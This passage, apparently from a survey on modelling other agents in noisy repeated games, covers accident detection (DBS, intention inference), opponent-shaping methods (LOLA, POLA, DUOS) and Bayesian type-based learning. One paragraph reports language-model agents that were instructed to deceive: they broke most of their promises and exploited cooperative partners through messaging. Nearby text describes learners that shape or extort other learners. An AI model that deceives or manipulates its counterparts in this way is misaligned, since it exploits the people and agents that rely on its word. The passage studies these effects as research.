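- Alternating should earn 5(1 − ε) + ε in the rounds when the learner defects and 3ε in the rounds when it cooperates, for an average of (5 − ε)/2.
- Always defecting should earn 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε.

Cooperation looks best up to ε = 0.2, alternation from there to one third, and permanent defection above one third.

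| Misreading rate | Best plan against the model | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Always cooperate | 2.70 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Alternate | 2.38 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | Always defect | 2.60 | 1 | 2 |

Further play does not reveal the error, because the learner keeps misreading at the same rate. A learner that discounts the future switches at a lower ε, because alternating yields the payoff of 5 first. With γ = 0.9, alternating looks better than cooperating once ε passes about 0.16.

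Now suppose the learner reads every move correctly, but the partner plays the opposite of its intended move with probability ε. The learner fits the same two probabilities, which are now correct. At ε = 0.25, alternating actually earns 2.38 a round, compared with 2.25 for steady cooperation. The learner cannot tell from the record alone which of the two cases it is in.

### How one accident becomes a feud

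Under execution noise, a learner can predict a fixed partner without inferring what the partner meant to do. Intentions matter more when both players react to each other's accidents. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another slip, which may restore cooperation or leave both defecting until the next. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round, however rare the slips. Two players who always meant to cooperate and slipped 10% of the time would each average 2.89.

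Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare three remedies for noise, none of which needs a model of the partner. The first is generosity, or leaving some defections unpunished. If two tit-for-tat players each forgive a third of defections, they average 2.74 points per round at a 10% slip rate. The second is win-stay, lose-shift. The third is contrition, in which a player who defects by accident accepts the punishment without retaliating.

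Contrition helps when players make the wrong move by accident, but not when they misread each other's moves. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes a contrite version of tit-for-tat that tracks each player's standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. If a player defects by accident, it cooperates in the next round while the other punishes it, and then both return to cooperation. But if a player misreads cooperation as defection, it retaliates. Its partner sees this as unprovoked and retaliates in turn, as in ordinary tit-for-tat. Contrition also requires players to know when their own moves have gone wrong.

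### The Derived Belief Strategy

In the noisy category of the 2005 prisoner's dilemma tournament, each intended move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. This execution noise was the only noise. Players saw what the other side had done but not whether it was deliberate.

For this setting, Au and Nau designed the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), which they present in *Accident or Intention* (2006). It exploits the fact that most programs written for this game follow fixed rules, so a move that breaks an established pattern is suspicious. DBS works as follows:

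1. It starts by assuming that the partner plays tit-for-tat. Its model has four entries, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.
2. When the partner has made the same move several times running after the same outcome, DBS adopts a firm rule that the partner always does so. Where it has no firm rule, it uses the partner's recent frequencies.
3. If a move breaks a firm rule, DBS keeps the rule and starts counting violations. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero.
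4. If the count passes a threshold, which was four in the best version, DBS concludes that the partner's policy has changed. It keeps the old rules as temporary defaults while it learns new ones, and drops the defaults once the evidence contradicts them.
5. Before each move, DBS searches for the plan with the highest expected payoff against its current model and plays the first move of that plan.

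The search looks 60 rounds ahead. Each round has four possible outcomes, so the full tree of possible futures is far too large to examine branch by branch. But the model's predictions depend only on the last outcome, which means that all branches with the same outcome in the same round have the same value. DBS therefore works backwards from the end, storing four values per round. Write *V*ₖ(*s*) for the best expected total from round *k* on when the previous outcome was *s*, and *p*ₛ for the modelled probability that the partner cooperates after *s*. Then, with the learner's move written first,

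$$V_k(s) = \max \begin{cases} p_s\,[3 + V_{k+1}(CC)] + (1-p_s)\,V_{k+1}(CD) \\ p_s\,[5 + V_{k+1}(DC)] + (1-p_s)\,[1 + V_{k+1}(DD)] \end{cases}$$

The top line is the value of cooperating, and the bottom line is the value of defecting. If the modeled agent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating has the higher value whatever happened in the last round.

Suppose a tit-for-tat partner defects by accident after a run of mutual cooperation. DBS earns nothing in that round, but it doesn't change its model of the partner and cooperates in the next. The partner copies that move, so mutual cooperation continues. DBS can also recover from its own accidental defections. When the partner retaliates, the defection looks unprovoked to DBS, which tolerates it.

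Recent frequencies alone give much less protection. DBS weights each round 0.75 times as heavily as the one after it, so all past rounds have at most the combined weight of four new observations. A single accident after long cooperation can therefore cut the estimated chance of cooperation from 1 to 0.75. Au and Nau calculate that, at this noise level, a player has an 84% chance of having accidents in two consecutive rounds at least once in a 200-round game.

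This tolerance makes DBS slower to respond when the partner really has changed. Au and Nau also point out that a "hypocrite" could play tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defect on purpose, and DBS would treat those defections as accidents.

DBS never defects just to see how the partner will react. Such experiments can correct false beliefs about situations that would not otherwise come up, but Au and Nau call them "a high-risk, low-payoff business" in this game. Many opponents adapt, so a probing defection could spoil a good relationship, and 200 rounds are usually too few to learn a complicated policy.

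### Why DBS came third

The best version of DBS finished third among 165 entries, with an average of 408.0 points per game. The two programs ahead of it, with 433.8 and 414.1, both had help from other entries. The rules allowed each participant to enter up to 20 programs, and some entered a "master" with 19 "slaves". The slaves recognised their master by a prearranged sequence of opening moves and then cooperated while it defected. They defected against every other program, which lowered the scores of the master's rivals.

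Au (2006), in *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, recalculated the scores with some of the slave programs removed. With nine fewer slaves in each team, DBS took first place. Au had also entered 20 programs, nine of them versions of DBS, and playing against the others could have raised the top DBS program's score. When Au removed most of his own programs, the scores of most other leading entries fell as well, so his programs had been cooperating widely rather than helping only one entry.

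Excluding the master-and-slave teams, DBS and its opponents both cooperated in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat. A more forgiving program, which retaliated only after two consecutive defections, did so in 55%, but it cooperated while its opponent defected in 20% of rounds, compared with 15% for DBS. That program finished 30th and tit-for-tat 33rd.

Au and Nau also entered a program that learned from recent frequencies without trying to detect accidents. It finished around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two. They attribute the gap between this program and DBS to the missing accident detection, although the program also had a forgiveness rule that DBS lacked.

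DBS has done well in later tournaments. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that DBS had the highest median score when 5% of moves were flipped, ahead of neural networks trained for those conditions. Such rankings depend on which strategies compete. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well in all of them.

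### A simpler model that scores higher

Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested DBS against 239 strategies at several noise levels. DBS was the strongest existing strategy at every level from 1% to 10%, but a simpler model of Hutter's did better. That model records how often the partner cooperates after each outcome, slips included, and computes a best response. It discounts past observations by a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.75, so it draws on the equivalent of about 100 observations rather than four. The longer memory may explain why frequencies worked for Hutter but failed in 2005. Firm rules are evidently not the only way to keep accidents from distorting the model.

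Hutter's full strategy adds a statistical test for accidents, which Au and Nau had suggested. It begins with a forgiving form of tit-for-tat that counts how often the partner defects after the learner has cooperated. If slips occur 10% of the time and the learner has cooperated 100 times, it should see about 10 such defections, with a standard deviation of 3. The learner keeps cooperating while the count is less than two standard deviations above the expected number, so the limit is 15. After 1,000 cooperations the limit is 118. A hypocrite can therefore add about five defections undetected in the first hundred rounds, but only about 18 in a thousand. The test needs the slip rate, which Hutter's player can estimate by comparing its own intended and actual moves.

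The strategy switches from forgiveness to a best response once its fitted model predicts a significantly higher score than forgiveness has earned. This beat all previous strategies at every noise level tested, but it did badly against a copy of itself. Each copy learns that the other is very forgiving and starts defecting, because that is the best response to such a player. Each then models the other as a defector and keeps defecting, which is also the best response to a defector. An added rule restored cooperation by returning the strategy to forgiveness when the best response earned less, but it slightly lowered the tournament score.

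Hutter reports that DBS declines similarly against a copy of itself. But in the 2005 tournament, DBS averaged about 580 points per game against its sister programs, which is what two players who always meant to cooperate would earn. The two results may not conflict, because Hutter's games between copies were five times as long, with half as much noise, and he used a later implementation.

### Intentions as hidden states

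DBS waits for more evidence before deciding whether a defection was deliberate. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) instead have the learner compute the probability that it was deliberate. Their model also has only execution noise, with slip rate ε. The partner's intention is a hidden state, and the partner's action is a noisy signal of it.

The learner first predicts how likely the partner is to intend cooperation. When it sees a defection, it compares the probability that the partner meant to cooperate but slipped with the probability that the partner meant to defect and did so. Suppose slips occur 10% of the time and the learner was 95% sure that the partner would mean to cooperate. An accidental defection then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and a deliberate one a probability of 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, so there is a 68% chance that the defection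 was an accident. If the learner had been only 80% sure, the chance would be 31%.

A single defection is therefore more likely to be an accident if the partner defects by accident more often than on purpose. This is the one-round forgiveness condition. Filtered fictitious play applies the same calculation to misread actions, but a misread defection lowers the learner's payoff only if the learner retaliates.

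When the learner plans over several rounds, Mahadew and Shock's condition compares lasting cooperative intent with lasting hostile intent. If the learner initially considers the two equally likely, it forgives any run with fewer defections than cooperative moves. The more likely it initially considers lasting cooperation, the more defections it forgives. This prior belief matters more when slips are frequent, because each observed move then reveals less about intent.

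The learner does not know how the partner reacts to events, so it estimates this from the intentions it infers, using add-one counts. It plans by active inference, a method from neuroscience that scores actions by both their payoffs and the information they bring. The baseline agent plans the same way but treats the actions themselves as the state, so it cannot represent an accident.

Mahadew and Shock ran each pairing for 5,000 rounds with each of 30 random seeds. Against tit-for-tat, the learner that inferred intentions kept a steady advantage over the baseline until the two converged at ε = 0.25. The advantage in points was probably small. In shorter tuning runs with the same settings, both agents averaged 2.57 points a round at ε = 0.10, and a player that always meant to cooperate with tit-for-tat would average only 2.64.

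The comparison also favours the learner because Mahadew and Shock gave it, but not the baseline, the true noise rate. They argue that an agent with no concept of intention could not use the rate properly. But they report that a baseline whose starting beliefs reflected the noise recovered much of the advantage, although its learning was biased. Knowing the noise rate may therefore explain a good part of the benefit.

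Forgiveness brought no advantage against win-stay, lose-shift. When nobody slips, a permanent defector alternates between earning 5 and 1 against this partner, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Both agents learned to exploit it, and the baseline scored slightly higher because it did so sooner. Forgiveness's advantage also largely disappeared in the stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator and it matters less whether a defection was deliberate.

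### Why two forgiving agents stopped cooperating

When two copies of the intention-inferring agent played each other, they did better than two baseline agents at ε = 0.05 and about as well at 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.15 their cooperation collapsed, while the baseline declined gradually. The table shows averages after 500 rounds of self-play, with a planning window of five rounds:

| Slip rate | Estimated chance that cooperative intent continues for one more round | Chance that it lasts five rounds | Defections forgiven in five rounds | Chance that a cooperative partner stays within the limit |
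|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.79 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.61 | 2 | 99.1% |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.26 | 2 | 97.3% |

The agents could still recognise accidents at ε = 0.15. They would have forgiven two defections in five rounds, and a partner that meant to cooperate throughout would almost never defect more than that. But the chance of facing such a partner had fallen to about one in four.

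The decline is self-reinforcing. A slip, or several close together, makes one agent doubt its partner and defect on purpose. The partner correctly infers that the defection was deliberate and retaliates. Both agents add these hostile moves to their counts, which lowers their estimates of each other's willingness to cooperate, so the next slip is more likely to provoke retaliation. At ε = 0.15, at least one of the two players slips in 28% of rounds, compared with 10% at ε = 0.05. Tit-for-tat stops this cycle because its rule never changes, so it returns to cooperation as soon as it sees the learner cooperate.

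This account fits the data, but the figures in the table do not prove it. The agents' estimates come from the same games in which cooperation was failing, so the low value at ε = 0.15 is partly a result of that failure. The forgiveness condition also treats every window without lasting cooperation as entirely hostile. An agent that meant to cooperate with 76% probability, independently in each round, would usually defect on purpose at least once in five rounds, but almost never in all five. Mahadew and Shock defend the simplification by arguing that play tends to settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

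Nor is the collapse inevitable. Mahadew and Shock repeated the self-play runs with different starting beliefs and measured how often both players actually cooperated. Slips limit this rate even when both players always mean to cooperate, to (1 − ε)²:

| Slip rate | Upper limit | No initial leaning | Expecting reciprocity | Expecting defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
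| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

Agents that started out expecting reciprocity came close to the limit at every noise level. Waiting longer between model updates also helped. In the tuning runs at ε = 0.10, pairs of agents with a five-round window both cooperated in 74% of rounds when they updated their models of each other every 50 rounds, but in only 17% when they updated them every five. DBS benefits from a similar delay when it keeps a rule in place after the first few violations.

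### Asking the other agent

Players who can talk can also explain an accident in words. Au and Nau describe a German soldier in the First World War who climbed onto his parapet after a salvo and apologised to the British, blaming the Prussian artillery. The British had reason to believe him because his unit had kept the peace until then.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested such explanations with agents built on Gemma 3 12B, a small language model. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a 10% slip rate, and could send each other messages in half of the games. In one game without messages, between two agents told only to maximise their payoffs, one defected in round 6 to test the other. The two then retaliated in different rounds, and by round 20 they had settled into permanent mutual defection.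 Across all the games, messages raised payoff-maximising agents' chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

Messages helped because these agents broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84%, and their messages were almost useless for predicting their next move. In the two-player game, partners eventually stopped cooperating with them. Players in a four-player game could not shut out a deceiver this way, because everyone shared the benefits of cooperation whether or not they had contributed. A deceptive agent playing with three agents that had been told not to exploit others earned 3.76 a round without messages and 7.13 with them.

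## Using a fitted model to anticipate another agent's learning

A best response is optimal against a fixed policy. If the other agent is also learning, the learner's current actions affect that agent's later behaviour, and a learner that can predict this effect can exploit it. Researchers call this opponent shaping. It requires a model that accurately predicts how the other agent's behaviour will change, as well as its next action.

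### Differentiating through the other agent's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. Every policy has parameters, such as the entries of a table or the weights of a neural network. Write θ¹ for the learner's parameters, θ² for the other agent's, and *V*¹ and *V*² for their expected discounted returns. An ordinary learner treats the other agent's policy as fixed and moves its own parameters a small step in the direction that raises its return fastest. If the other agent learns in this way, its next step is

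$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

Here ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size. A LOLA learner tries to raise the return it will earn after that step, *V*¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). For small steps this is about *V*¹ + (Δθ²)ᵀ∇*V*¹, with the gradient taken over θ². Differentiating with respect to θ¹, and ignoring the effect of θ¹ on that last gradient, gives the update:

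$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The first term is the ordinary learner's update, with step size δ. The second, the shaping term, is the product of two quantities. One measures how much the learner would gain from a change in each of the other agent's parameters. The other, a mixed second derivative, measures how changing the learner's policy would alter the other agent's next learning step.

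A small case of the prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Suppose a partner cooperates in every round with probability *p* = 0.5, whatever has happened before, and learns by adjusting *p*. The learner cooperates with probability (1 + *r*)/2 after the partner cooperates and (1 − *r*)/2 after it defects. At *r* = 0 the learner flips a coin, and at *r* = 1 it plays tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting, the derivatives are:

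- ∂*V*¹/∂*r* = 0, so an ordinary learner has no reason to become more responsive.
- ∂*V*²/∂*p* = −1.5 + 3.5*r*, so the partner learns to defect if *r* is below 3/7 and to cooperate if *r* is above it.
- ∂*V*¹/∂*p* = 3.5 − 1.5*r*, so the learner always gains when the partner cooperates more.

The mixed derivative is 3.5. At *r* = 0 the shaping term is therefore 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, multiplied by the step sizes, and the LOLA learner moves towards tit-for-tat.

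Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA learners that knew each other's parameters averaged −1.06 a round, and pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When a LOLA learner played an ordinary learner, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54, so both did better than ordinary learners did against each other.

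When two LOLA learners interact, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. Yet an agent that correctly assumed its partner was using LOLA earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 it would have earned by using LOLA itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that many later shaping methods share LOLA's assumption, and that dropping it leads to an endless regress of agents predicting each other's predictions.

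### Why the update needs parameters as well as behaviour

The shaping term contains derivatives with respect to θ², which depend on how the other agent's parameters determine its policy. Suppose the partner in the example stores a number θ and cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*k*θ)) for some constant *k*. At *p* = 0.5, each of the two derivatives gains a factor of *k*/4, so the shaping term gains a factor of *k*²/16. The shaping term is therefore four times as large for a partner with *k* = 2 as for one with *k* = 1, even though the two behave identically today and cannot be distinguished from records of their current behaviour.

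With more parameters, how a partner stores them can also change the predicted direction of learning. Let *a* and *b* be the partner's log-odds of cooperating in two situations, and suppose the partner would gain equally from a small rise in either. If it stores *a* and *b* separately, its next step raises both by the same amount. If it stores *u* and *v*, with *a* = *u* and *b* = *v* − 2*u*, the same learning rule lowers *a* and raises *b* by three times as much.

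An agent can rarely see a rival's parameters, so Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them. The learner fits parameters θ̂² by maximum likelihood and uses them in the update in place of θ². It refits them to the most recent data because the other agent keeps changing. The learner must still know the other agent's payoffs, which determine *V*², and assume a learning rule and step size for that agent.

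"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" compares LOLA learners that use true and fitted parameters in the Coin Game, which spreads the prisoner's dilemma over many moves. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Over 10 training runs, LOLA learners with access to each other's true parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Those with fitted parameters did so about 60% of the time, and ordinary learners collected coins indiscriminately. If a share *f* of the coins goes to the agent of the same colour, the pair earns a combined 2*f* − 1 points per coin. The three kinds of learner therefore earned about 0.6, 0.2 and 0 points per coin, so fitting the parameters removed two thirds of the benefit.

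Foerster and colleagues attribute the problem to redundancy in neural networks. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, so fitting to actions cannot recover the true weights, and the errors make the gradients both biased and more variable. Their example, reordering the units in a layer, changes neither the network's behaviour nor the shaping term, because that term is a sum over all the parameters and their order doesn't affect it. In many networks, however, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it preserves the behaviour but changes the gradients.

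The figures are doubtful. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) describe the published results as irreproducible. They found bugs in the original game code, including one that settled every tie in favour of the red agent.

### Defining the update by behaviour

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the problem directly. They gave networks of the same design two different sets of weights that produced the same policy, and applied one LOLA update to each. The resulting policies were very different. Their remedy, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures the size of a learning step by how much the behaviour changes. In terms of returns, the learner chooses its new policy by solving

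$$\max_{\pi}\; V^1\big(\pi, \rho(\pi)\big) - \beta_{\text{out}}\, D(\pi^1 \,\|\, \pi)$$

where ρ(π) is the policy that the learner expects the other agent to adopt in reply:

$$\rho(\pi) = \arg\max_{\rho}\; V^2(\pi, \rho) - \beta_{\text{in}}\, D(\pi^2 \,\|\, \rho)$$

π¹ and π² are the two current policies, *D* is a divergence between policies (the experiments use KL divergence), and the two β values control how strongly each agent holds back from changing its behaviour. Parameters appear nowhere, so if the solutions are unique, two models that behave alike must lead to the same new behaviour. In the example above, a small reply by the partner changes *p* by (∂*V*²/∂*p*)/(4β_in), whatever the value of *k*. LOLA is what remains of POLA after replacing both objectives with straight-line approximations and the divergence with the squared distance between parameters.

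Solving these problems exactly is usually intractable, so in practice the learner takes many gradient steps towards the solution. To isolate the effect of parameters, Zhao and colleagues let learners fit a model of their partner with unlimited data, and varied only the form of the model. The learners' own policies were tables throughout. The figures are average probabilities of cooperation after training:

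| Form of the opponent model | LOLA, after mutual cooperation | LOLA, after only the partner defected | POLA, after mutual cooperation | POLA, after only the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Neural network | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Table with mixed parameters | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

In the last row, changing one parameter shifts the policy in every situation, as *u* and *v* did above. LOLA failed there, although POLA did not. But LOLA did well with a neural network as its opponent model, so redundancy does not always spoil the update. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the other agent's predicted step, which usually moves towards defection anyway, is less sensitive to the choice of parameters than the learner's own step. It is therefore unclear how much of the original gap in the Coin Game came from redundancy and how much from ordinary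 fitting errors.

In harder tests, the policies were recurrent networks, which can use the whole history. POLA nearly eliminated the difference between using true and fitted parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma, averaged over ten runs, POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and usually defected against an opponent that always defected, and they behaved similarly with fitted models. In the corrected Coin Game, agents with fitted models cooperated slightly less than agents with the true parameters, probably because of noise in the fit. LOLA agents often ended up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma and quickly learned to defect in the Coin Game, even with the true parameters.

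To fit its model, each learner observed 20 million rounds between sets of updates (200 batches of 2,000 games, each 50 rounds long), and its partner's policy did not change during that time. The experiments show that POLA can cope with redundant parameters, but they provide little evidence about how it handles a partner that changes while the learner is still gathering data.

### When the model lags behind

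A model fitted to past actions lags behind an agent that is learning. Fitting it only to recent actions reduces the lag but makes the estimate noisier, so the best window length depends on how fast the agent is changing.

Suppose a partner's probability of cooperating has been falling by *v* = 0.001 a round and has now reached *p* = 0.5. A learner that averages the last *n* moves will overestimate it by about *vn*/2, and the variance of its estimate is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The typical error combines the two:

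| Moves in the window | Error from lag | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 80 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Minimising the mean squared error gives the best window:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{v^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

The best window here is about 80 moves. If the partner changed eight times more slowly, the best window would be four times as long and the typical error would halve. But as long as the partner keeps changing at the same speed, further play does not reduce the error. Shaping makes the problem worse, because a learner that changes its partner also makes its own data go out of date sooner.

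A learner can also model how its partner's policy is changing. If it fits a straight line through the last 400 moves and extends it to the next round, its forecast has no lag in this example and a standard deviation of about 0.05. This is more accurate than the best simple average, but the forecast will overshoot if the partner stops changing or reverses direction.

Davies, Tian and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*, use a neural network to learn from examples how an opponent's play changes. Their system, LeMOL, condenses each episode into a short summary. One recurrent network processes the summaries in order and updates its description of the opponent after each one, while a second tracks the current episode. LeMOL uses both networks to predict the opponent's next action. They trained the system by maximum likelihood on complete learning runs, in which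 both agents started untrained and continued until their policies settled.

The test was a game where an attacker heads for one of two landmarks and a defender, who does not know which, tries to keep it away. The attacker learned by MADDPG, and the defender used LeMOL. Over 15 runs, LeMOL's predictions were more accurate and steadier than those of a version without the part that tracks learning. The LeMOL defender did about as well as a standard MADDPG defender, even though only the MADDPG defender had access to the attacker's policy.

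LOLA assumes a learning rule for the opponent, whereas LeMOL estimates one from data and needs neither the opponent's parameters nor its payoffs. But LeMOL needs several earlier learning runs against the same kind of learner. Davies and colleagues tested it only against MADDPG, so the results do not show how well it would work against an opponent that learned differently. LeMOL also only predicts the opponent's learning and is not designed to influence it.

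### Shaping without the other agent's parameters

Newer methods avoid the other agent's parameters by working with quantities that are easier to estimate. One such method, Advantage Alignment, uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the agent's average action in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which for two agents is

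$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k\Big) A^2_t$$

*A*¹ and *A*² are the advantages of the learner and the other agent, and β sets the strength of shaping. The second term favours actions that help the other agent if the learner has done better than expected so far, and actions that hurt the other agent if the learner has done worse. This produces a kind of reciprocity, and the learner needs only an estimate of how actions affect the other agent's rewards.

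*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) describes an agent that learns to influence what other agents believe. In games with secret roles, observers infer a player's role from its actions, and the agent differentiates through its own model of that inference. Errors in the model build up as the agent looks further ahead. If the modelled log-probability of each action is off by at most *e*, the predicted beliefs after *k* steps can be off by up to 2*ke*, summed over all roles. In Rescue-the-General, one such game, the agent won 10% of games without shaping, 20% when it looked three steps ahead and 7% at five steps. This fits the theory, but the standard error of the three-step result was 14 percentage points, so the apparent gain may be due to chance. The evidence is stronger in Avalon, a social deduction game, where modelling each observer's view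 separately raised the win rate from 34% to 56%. All these opponents had trained alongside the agent, and Sane and colleagues leave open whether the methods would work against opponents it had not trained with.

A third approach is to learn shaping by trial and error over a long horizon. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) shows that when only one agent anticipates the others' learning, its task reduces to an ordinary reward-maximisation problem. During training, that agent plays through many of the others' updates and learns which behaviour yields more reward over the whole period. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language-model agents to shape opponents with different initial policies. In matching pennies, a two-move game similar to rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's initial policy made no difference.

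In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas without any explicit shaping. Half the games were against other learning agents and half against random fixed policies, and the agents weren't told which kind of partner they faced. They learned to infer their partner's policy during a game and adapt to it. This made them vulnerable to extortion, in which a player pressures an adaptable partner into cooperating more than the player does. When two such agents played each other, each pushed the other to cooperate, and both ended up cooperating. Mutual inference had the opposite effect on the intention-inferring agents described earlier, whose cooperation collapsed as slips became more common. Weis and colleagues also found that agents defected if they trained only against other learners,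 or if they knew from the start whom they were playing.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest recent comparison. Its method, DUOS, uses a neural network as its learning rule. After each 20-round match, the network adjusts the learner's policy using the learner's payoffs and record of play, including an add-one estimate of how often the opponent took each action in each situation. DUOS therefore still fits a model of the opponent, but the model covers only the latest match. Lee, Wang and colleagues trained the network over many simulated learning runs, against copies of itself, ordinary learners, fixed policies and opponents built to exploit it.

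In their prisoner's dilemma tournament, each pair played 50 matches, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. These are six of the nine entrants:

| Method | Knowledge of the opponent's policy | Knows its payoffs | Assumes a learning rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Observed actions | No | No | 2.18 |
| LOLA, fitted | Model fitted to actions | Yes | Yes | 1.96 |
| SHAPER | Observed actions | No | No | 1.94 |
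| M-FOS | True policy | No | No | 1.91 |
| POLA, fitted | Model fitted to actions | Yes | Yes | 1.79 |
| Ordinary learner | True policy | No | No | 1.64 |

SHAPER and M-FOS learn to shape by trial and error before the tournament. Fitted LOLA came second even with only 20 rounds of observations between updates. POLA's lower score is consistent with the earlier results, because both methods represented policies as simple tables, which have little of the redundancy POLA was designed to handle. Fitted POLA scored higher than fitted LOLA in two of the other three matrix games.

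DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 93% of rounds but exploited ordinary learners. By the end of a series, an ordinary learner was cooperating 93% of the time and DUOS only 16%. Lee and colleagues then replayed each series with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The ordinary learner cooperated only 14% of the time, so the changes in DUOS's policy had induced the earlier cooperation.

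Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the published prisoner's dilemma results of Advantage Alignment in any of six runs, and left it out of the tournament. DUOS did no shaping in the Coin Game. Its learned rule there was almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning, probably because that version of the rule could only rescale the usual update. DUOS finished third of five, behind SHAPER and M-FOS.

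M-FOS and SHAPER did poorly against each other in chicken, a game in which each player earns 3 if both swerve and nothing if neither does. M-FOS averaged 0.06 a round and SHAPER 0.26, because neither would swerve. Lee and colleagues suspect this happened because both had trained only against ordinary learners that could be pushed into swerving.

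## Keeping beliefs over a finite set of candidate policies

A learner that can list the policies its partner might be following needs far less data than one that must estimate every probability from scratch. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2014) analyses Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), a general algorithm for this situation. It is named after John Harsanyi, who introduced the idea that each player has one of several hidden types, and Richard Bellman, who developed the equation that the algorithm uses to plan ahead. Coordination is "ad hoc" when the agents have arranged nothing beforehand.

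### From candidates to actions

A candidate can be any program that turns the history into a probability for each action, including one that learns as it plays. An expert can write the list, or a computer can generate it from the game's rules or from records of earlier players. Write π*ₖ*(*a* | *H*) for the probability that candidate *k* gives to action *a* after history *H*. The prior *P*(*k*) is the probability that the learner gives to candidate *k* before play begins. After *t* rounds, the posterior is

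$$\Pr(k \mid H_t) = \frac{P(k)\, L(H_t \mid k)}{\sum_m P(m)\, L(H_t \mid m)}, \qquad L(H_t \mid k) = \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi_k(a_\tau \mid H_{\tau-1})$$

*L* is the likelihood from the earlier sections. Instead of keeping only the best-fitting model, the learner keeps them all and weights each by its prior and its fit. It then computes the expected value of each of its own actions *x*:

$$E(x \mid H) = \sum_k \Pr(k \mid H) \sum_a \pi_k(a \mid H) \Big[ u(x, a) + \gamma \max_{x'} E(x' \mid H, x, a) \Big]$$

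Here *u*(*x*, *a*) is the learner's payoff for the round, and (*H*, *x*, *a*) is the history with that round added. If the game has several states, the formula also averages over the possible next states. HBA plays the action with the highest value.

Suppose the candidates in the prisoner's dilemma are unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and unconditional defection. Each has a prior of one third, and nobody makes mistakes. If the partner cooperates in round 1, the probability of unconditional defection falls to zero and the other two rise to one half each, where they stay until the learner defects.

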